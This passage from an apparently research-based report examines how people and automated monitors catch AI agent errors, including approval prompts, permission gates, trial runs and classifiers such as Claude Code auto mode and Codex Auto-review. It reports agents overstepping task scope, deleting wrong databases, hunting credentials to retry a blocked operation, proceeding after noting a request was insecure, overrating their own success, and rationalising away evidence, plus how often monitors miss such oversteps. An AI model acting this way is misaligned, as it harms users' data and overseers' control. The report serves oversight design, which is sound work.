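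Errors of scope pose a different problem, because the person has to compare an action with the task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a simulation in which 34 people approved or refused every action of an assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. They approved 40 percent of the actions that went beyond its task. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, as when 30 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action the rate falls to 32 percent, but 12 people let the assistant read private messages and 12 let it read bank transactions.

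A clearer record of the agent's work may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched one person accept a log entry that listed three items in a shopping cart when the browser showed two. They then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

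### When human checks work

People do catch errors when they have their own information and can override the system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. A tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault entered zeros for some of the data and made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the call itself and the family's records. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the study provides less evidence about how people respond to large errors.

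Undivided attention also helps people notice failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions in a flight simulation. When participants also had to steer and manage fuel, they detected far fewer failures of an automated monitor if its reliability stayed constant than if it changed every ten minutes. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the system was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently. Uber instead divided its operator's attention by giving one person the work of two. The sessions were much shorter than a work shift, so the result does not show that a dedicated watcher stays alert all day.

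Warnings have a smaller effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified invented tissue samples with an AI system that was always wrong about one type. Students who had read that 20 percent of its recommendations were wrong made errors on 13 percent of samples of that type, compared with 29 percent for students given no accuracy information. In a later experiment, people who used the AI after a general warning still did worse than people who worked alone.

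An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts have it too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial with 44 physicians, supports this. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, but those given flawed advice in half their cases scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those given unaltered advice. Warnings and training can apparently reduce the bias but not remove it.

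Feedback on specific mistakes may help more. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results from the first three tasks, the participants fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. A larger share of their checks led them to the fault, though they did not check more often. Some of this gain may come from practice.

### Objects, quantities and scope

When a system mistook one object for another, people usually noticed within seconds or days, because an aircraft pitched up or an antenna lost its signal. The hospital score and Facebook's ranking pursued the wrong quantity, and their errors lasted for years. No single patient's score looked wrong, and the problem appeared only when somebody compared many patients. GPT-4o also pursued the wrong quantity, but users could see the flattery in individual answers.

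Whether anyone noticed a scope error depended on who suffered the loss. PocketOS needed its database and noticed the loss within minutes, while the companies that Anthropic's agents broke into noticed nothing. The categories can also overlap. Antigravity deleted the wrong object, most of which was outside the scope of the request.

In many cases, the system had or could have obtained the information it needed to avoid the error. The 737, the Uber car and Antigravity already had it, but their designers had not connected it to the decision. The PocketOS agent could have asked for it, whereas the Patriot battery in Kuwait needed a better link to other units. The hospital score is different. Its inputs included diagnoses, but no amount of patient data could establish that the hospital wanted to find need instead of cost, so people had to specify that.

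The newest systems can also explain evidence away. Mythos 5 produced reasons to call the real internet fake, whereas a football tracker just discards a ball outside the gate. More evidence of the same kind may therefore not help much. In the Opus 4.7 replays, a note about permission worked far better than further proof that the company was real. People can resist evidence too, as the Gettysburg's crew did.

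### What published incidents leave out

These cases don't show how often false locks happen, because an error usually becomes public only when somebody notices it and the consequences are serious or strange enough to report. Suppose that 1,000 false locks occur and 100 of them cause serious harm. If half of the serious cases and 1 percent of the others become public, that makes 50 serious cases and 9 others. Serious cases then make up about 85 percent of the published cases but only 10 percent of all false locks.

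The same selection bias affects the generalisation about people. A driver who corrects the steering in time does not prompt an investigation. Huang's earlier corrections in Mountain View became known only because he later died at the same spot. The table therefore probably makes human checks look worse than they are. It also leaves out an unknown number of quiet errors that no human check has caught.

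Organisations add to the problem by keeping faults private. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that technical faults like the one in Allegheny County are not uncommon, but that organisations do not often disclose them.

Incident databases can bring similar cases together, as they did after Eindhoven, but a pattern is easy to miss when reports are misfiled. Voluntary reports also cannot establish how often such events happen, because nobody knows how many went unreported.

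Even when reporting is mandatory, a company can report only the events it learns of, and Tesla could learn of them more easily than Ford. A complete count would still need a denominator, such as miles driven with the system on, to give a rate.

Searching all the records, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong, comes closer to giving a failure rate. Anthropic's search of its test runs found attacks that had gone unnoticed, but it did not produce a usable rate. In Allegheny County, the researchers could recalculate past scores and compare them with the ones staff had seen, so their study also included wrong scores that had led to no known harm.

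## What checks work for AI agents

Controlled tests can show what makes an AI agent more likely to act on the wrong target. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 69 routine jobs in software operations, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, with 32 versions of the instruction for each job. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Everything else about the job stayed the same, so differences in the agents' behaviour came from the wording.

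How clearly the instruction identified the target had the largest effect on whether the agent hit the wrong one. Among runs in which the agent acted, it hit a wrong target 9.6 percent of the time when the instruction gave a unique name, and 75.1 percent of the time when the instruction used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, raising wrong targets from 31.9 to 50.4 percent.

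The stakes hardly affected the agents' behavior. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 percent when it would reach shared or production systems, and they hit wrong targets equally often in both cases. Several of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off, so a stronger model under supervision would probably do better.

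### One deletion request

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "delete the old bookings database". A read-only request, which cannot damage anything, lists what the company has.

| Name | Identifier | Environment | Last change | Bookings stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bookings | db-71a4 | Production | A minute ago | 412,000 |
| bookings-old | db-20c9 | Production | Yesterday | 96,000 |
| bookings-old | db-8e35 | Staging | Seven months ago | 900 |

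A developer asks an agent to delete the database bookings-old, but two databases have that name. The staging copy seems more likely to be the one the developer means, but it might be the other, so the agent asks. The developer picks db-8e35, and every later command should use that identifier because it refers to only one database.

An identifier is reliable only if the lookup that produced it found the right target. The PocketOS agent's request contained a precise identifier, but it belonged to a volume that nobody had asked the agent to delete.

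The developer can also state the scope of the task, for example "delete db-8e35 and change nothing else." In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by giving Claude Code 76 harmless jobs, each with and without a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the passage increased how often the agent overstepped, from 0 to 17.1 percent of runs with the model GLM-4.6 and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one job, the agent was asked to tidy up a folder and deleted the only copy of some production credentials.

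In a larger set of jobs, where the phrasing, files and traps also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Stating scope is still worth doing because it takes only one sentence, but Anthropic's replays suggested that such a reminder also becomes less effective as an agent's work goes on. *SNARE* (2026) reports overstepping in 19.5 percent of 10,000 runs across several agents and models, in scenarios designed to provoke it.

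A narrow credential limits what an agent can do. If the agent's token works only in staging, it can't delete a database outside staging, such as db-20c9. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules with a gate that refuses forbidden requests. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents took forbidden actions in 4 of 60 runs. With the gate, they took none, although the gate had to refuse requests in 5 of 90 steps.

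One agent in that study tried the same forbidden operation seven times. It used every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, much as the PocketOS agent had used a stray token. The gate blocked every attempt because it refused the operation regardless of the credential. Giving the agent only a staging token would not provide this protection if the agent could find a production token in a nearby file, and it would not stop the agent from deleting the wrong database within staging.

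### Trial runs

Before deleting the database db-8e35, the agent can ask for a trial run, which shows what the command would do. The output should list only one staging database with 900 bookings. If it also lists backups or a production service that still uses the data, the agent should stop.

Trial runs matter because a command's effects may not be clear from its text. The command `make clean`, for example, runs whatever instructions a project's Makefile contains under that name, which may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network off, and records changes to files, attempted connections and output. A separate language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If it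 approves, the changes stand. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

One test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool could destroy a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of tasks with Caper, at least 35.3 percent with each of six existing systems, and 71.6 percent with no approval step. Caper wrongly blocked only 1.0 percent of matching tasks with a harmless tool. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the harm rate was 6.7 percent with Caper and at least 14.8 percent with the others.

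Running the command to see its actual effects mainly reduced false alarms. When the same model had to predict those effects by reading the command and its files, it prevented slightly more of the hidden harm but blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless tasks.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its snapshot. The PocketOS deletion was a request to a remote service, so Caper could have recorded the attempted connection but not its effect on the database. The service itself has to offer a trial run for such deletions, or at least a delay like the one Railway added after the incident.

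### Whether agents know when they have failed

An agent takes these precautions unprompted only if it notices it might be wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. They then had a second agent, built on the same model, inspect each solution and estimate the chance it was correct.

| Model | Solutions that worked | Average estimate |
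|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

The estimates were too high, and they also ranked the solutions badly. Given one solution that worked and one that failed, the working one had the higher estimate only 51 to 58 percent of the time, when chance would give 50. A developer could correct the overconfidence fairly easily by subtracting 40 points from every estimate, but that would not improve the ranking. A rule that sent low-confidence work to a person would still have chosen the work almost at random.

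Confidence estimates made during the work were no better. Confidence fell as the task went on in 97 percent of Claude's attempts and 71 percent of GPT's, but the drop was about as large in successful attempts as in failed ones.

Telling the second agent to look for bugs helped. The share of failed solutions that it gave at least a 70 percent chance of working dropped from 72 to 45 percent. In one case, a small change to a library catalogue failed after an ordinary reviewer had given it an 85 percent chance of working. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the change a 25 percent chance. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions alike, so it didn't help tell them apart.

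Other researchers look for signs of failure that do not depend on what the agent writes about itself. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used the internal activity of three fairly small models to predict success, and did so better than methods based on the models' output. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) combines confidence signals from the whole course of a task. Both approaches look more promising than asking the agent, but they predict whether it will complete its task. An agent that deletes db-20c9 without errors may show few signs of trouble, because as far as it can tell the task went well.

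### Ambiguous and impossible instructions

Computer-use agents work with a mouse and keyboard. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, gave nine models 90 desktop tasks that a sensible assistant would question. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without reading either, and deleted all the files. In another, the user asks the agent to set aside 20,000 GB on a 54 GB disk.

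The researchers call the tendency to continue regardless "blind goal-directedness", and found it in 80.8 percent of runs on average. In the 30 ambiguous tasks, agents set out to do something undesirable 74.0 percent of the time and finished doing it 42.6 percent of the time. The researchers designed the tasks to bring out this behaviour and tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents do this in ordinary work.

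Instructing agents to pause and consider the context before each step cut the rate from 63.3 to 21.1 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4 to 44.4 percent for GPT-4.1. But some agents identified the problem and continued anyway. For example, o4-mini wrote that the file permissions a user had requested were insecure, recommended safer ones, and then set the insecure ones.

How often an agent asks a question depends on the model and the software around it. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40 percent of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7 percent. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex tool, but only 10.5 percent in another tool, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the agent an explicit way to ask. Agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but hardly more often when a mistake would do more damage.

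### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines everyday use of Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13 percent) and to get approval before acting (11 percent). Anthropic does not know whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

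Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did (in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with about 5 percent), but they also let it run without approving anything in more sessions (over 40 percent, compared with about 20 percent). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

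Approval prompts seem to get much less attention. Users accept 97 percent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would accept most of them too. To test attention directly, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. At one point in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

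Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, while those who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused it about 5 percent of the time. This looks like automation complacency. The testers may have been careless because none of their own work was at risk, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic alternative does better. But even if people were three times as careful with their own projects, they would still miss more than half of such commands.

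Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, but they suggest that people read a plan more carefully than a command. The developer in the database example would probably approve a command containing either database code, but would probably give a useful answer if asked "db-20c9 in production or db-8e35 in staging?"

### Automatic review

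Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that replaces most approval prompts. Claude Code can read files, search, and edit files inside the project folder without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a language-model classifier, which Anthropic has also run on replays of its own incidents. A fast first stage either allows or flags each action, and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same information and decides whether to block it.

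The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Leaving out the explanations keeps an agent from arguing its way past the check, as Mythos 5 might have done with its theory that the internet was fake. Leaving out the results makes it harder for malicious text in a file or web page to influence the classifier, but it also means the classifier would never receive the list of three databases.

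In a similar example from Anthropic, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name. The classifier should block this because the user never identified that job. If the developer has typed "db-8e35", the classifier can compare the command with that identifier.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff, and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped.

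| | Harmless actions blocked | Oversteps missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it took "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The Opus 4.7 agent made similar errors of scope when it attacked a real company.

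Auto mode did far worse when permitted and forbidden targets were side by side. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of 253 actions in which auto mode missed 81.0 percent of oversteps and blocked 19.8 percent of acceptable actions. Some of the oversteps were edits inside the project, which the classifier does not review, but it still missed 70.3 percent of oversteps among the kinds of action it does review. The test used deliberately ambiguous requests, so it overstates the everyday miss rate, but it is closer to the database example than Anthropic's 52 cases are.

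Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of that gap may come from differences in their work.

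OpenAI's Codex has a comparable system called Auto-review. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files but cannot use the network. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether it may. According to OpenAI's documentation, this changes the reviewer without widening the agent's permissions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists things to block, including searches for credentials and destructive actions that risk irreversible damage.

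Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

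In tests, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases of overstepping. This does not show that it is better than auto mode, because the two companies used different cases. Both systems also leave some actions unchecked where the agent does most of its work. Auto-review would have examined Antigravity's command to erase a whole drive, which reached far outside the project, but it would not examine a command that deleted the wrong folder within the sandbox.

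### The arithmetic of rare errors

Wrong targets are rare, so a monitor for agents has the same problem with false alarms as Patriot's classifier had in Iraq. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 2 of them have the wrong target. A monitor that catches 80 percent of wrong targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other actions raises, on average, 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 true alarms and 998 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

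1.6 / (1.6 + 9.98) ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven. The same calculation with the rates Anthropic measured shows why auto mode has a second stage.

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1.6 | 10.0 | 14% |
| Auto mode, first stage alone | 1.9 | 84.8 | 2% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 1.7 | 4.0 | 29% |

The second stage wrongly dismisses about one in nine true alarms but removes 95 percent of the false ones. In auto mode a false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way. If every alarm went to a person, the first stage alone would interrupt that person needlessly about once every 12 actions, and people would soon stop reading the alarms.

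Reviewing only irreversible actions can also cut false alarms. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimated that 0.8 percent of actions by agents using its models were irreversible. How much this helps depends on how many of the wrong-target actions are irreversible. The table uses the same example monitor, with its 80 percent and 1 percent rates.

| Actions reviewed | Wrong targets among them | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
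|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 14% |
| 8 irreversible | 2 | 1.6 | 0.06 | 96% |
| 8 irreversible | 1 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 92% |
| 8 irreversible | 0.016 (same rate as elsewhere) | 0.013 | 0.08 | 14% |

If both wrong-target actions are irreversible, nearly every alarm is real. If irreversible actions go wrong no more often than others, still only one in seven alarms is real, but the monitor raises one about every 11,000 actions instead of every 86, so a person has time to investigate each one properly. With only eight actions to review, the developer could also use a stricter monitor. One that caught 95 percent of wrong targets and wrongly flagged 10 percent of other actions would raise fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 actions, compared with about 100 if it reviewed everything.

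The other 992 actions get no review, so somebody has to notice and reverse any that hit the wrong target. It is also not always clear which actions are irreversible. Anthropic had Claude judge about a million actions one at a time, without following what each led to. Railway let users recover a volume deleted from the dashboard, but deletion through the programming interface was permanent. Delayed deletion makes the action reversible, but the monitor needs information about which services offer it. The rule also has to come from outside the agent, since the agents Ji and colleagues tested barely changed their behaviour when the stakes rose.

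### Fatigue, speed and shared mistakes

People tend to remove checks they find tiresome. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. A check that interrupts too often can therefore leave a system less protected than a laxer one. This is a good argument against asking users to approve every command, but not against asking them to confirm the target once or to approve the few actions that nobody can undo.

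The checks seem to slow agents only modestly. Caper took 3.2 seconds for a typical approval, about the same as a model that judged the command without running it. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, although those who adopted it may already have been more productive.

Asking before continuing may not greatly reduce the work agents finish, either. Qu and colleagues ran the same three models in four agent tools. Agents overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 5.4 to 27.7 percent in the three more permissive tools. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks, but Qu and colleagues excluded OpenHands runs that timed out, which may make its results look better than they are.

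Checks that repeat the agent's mistake are harder to fix. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict the outcome of each task in advance, all three agreed on 87 percent of tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. Adding a second or third similar model would have made a wrong answer look more certain. Claude Code has a feature that lets the agent work until a separate evaluator decides it has met its goal. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the evaluator cannot run commands or read files and judges only what the agent has put into the conversation. If the agent reports that it has removed the old database, the evaluator cannot check which database it removed.

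Independent evidence reduces this problem, as it did for the spacecraft. Caper's approver gets a record of effects, and the agent does not write that record. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that showed the agent its own changes and left it to undo any harm. The agent undid nothing in 36 of 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. They ran auto mode on the same tasks, using other companies' models, and 62.7 percent ended in harm. When they replaced its classifier with Caper and kept the models, the figure fell to 6.9 percent.

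No check on the agent can fully correct a mistake in the request. If the developer types db-20c9 by accident and supplies a production token for it, the identifier, scope and credential will all match, and a classifier that compares the command with the request will detect no mismatch. A trial run that reports 96,000 bookings might still make the developer stop. If it doesn't, delaying the deletion would leave time to notice the mistake. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
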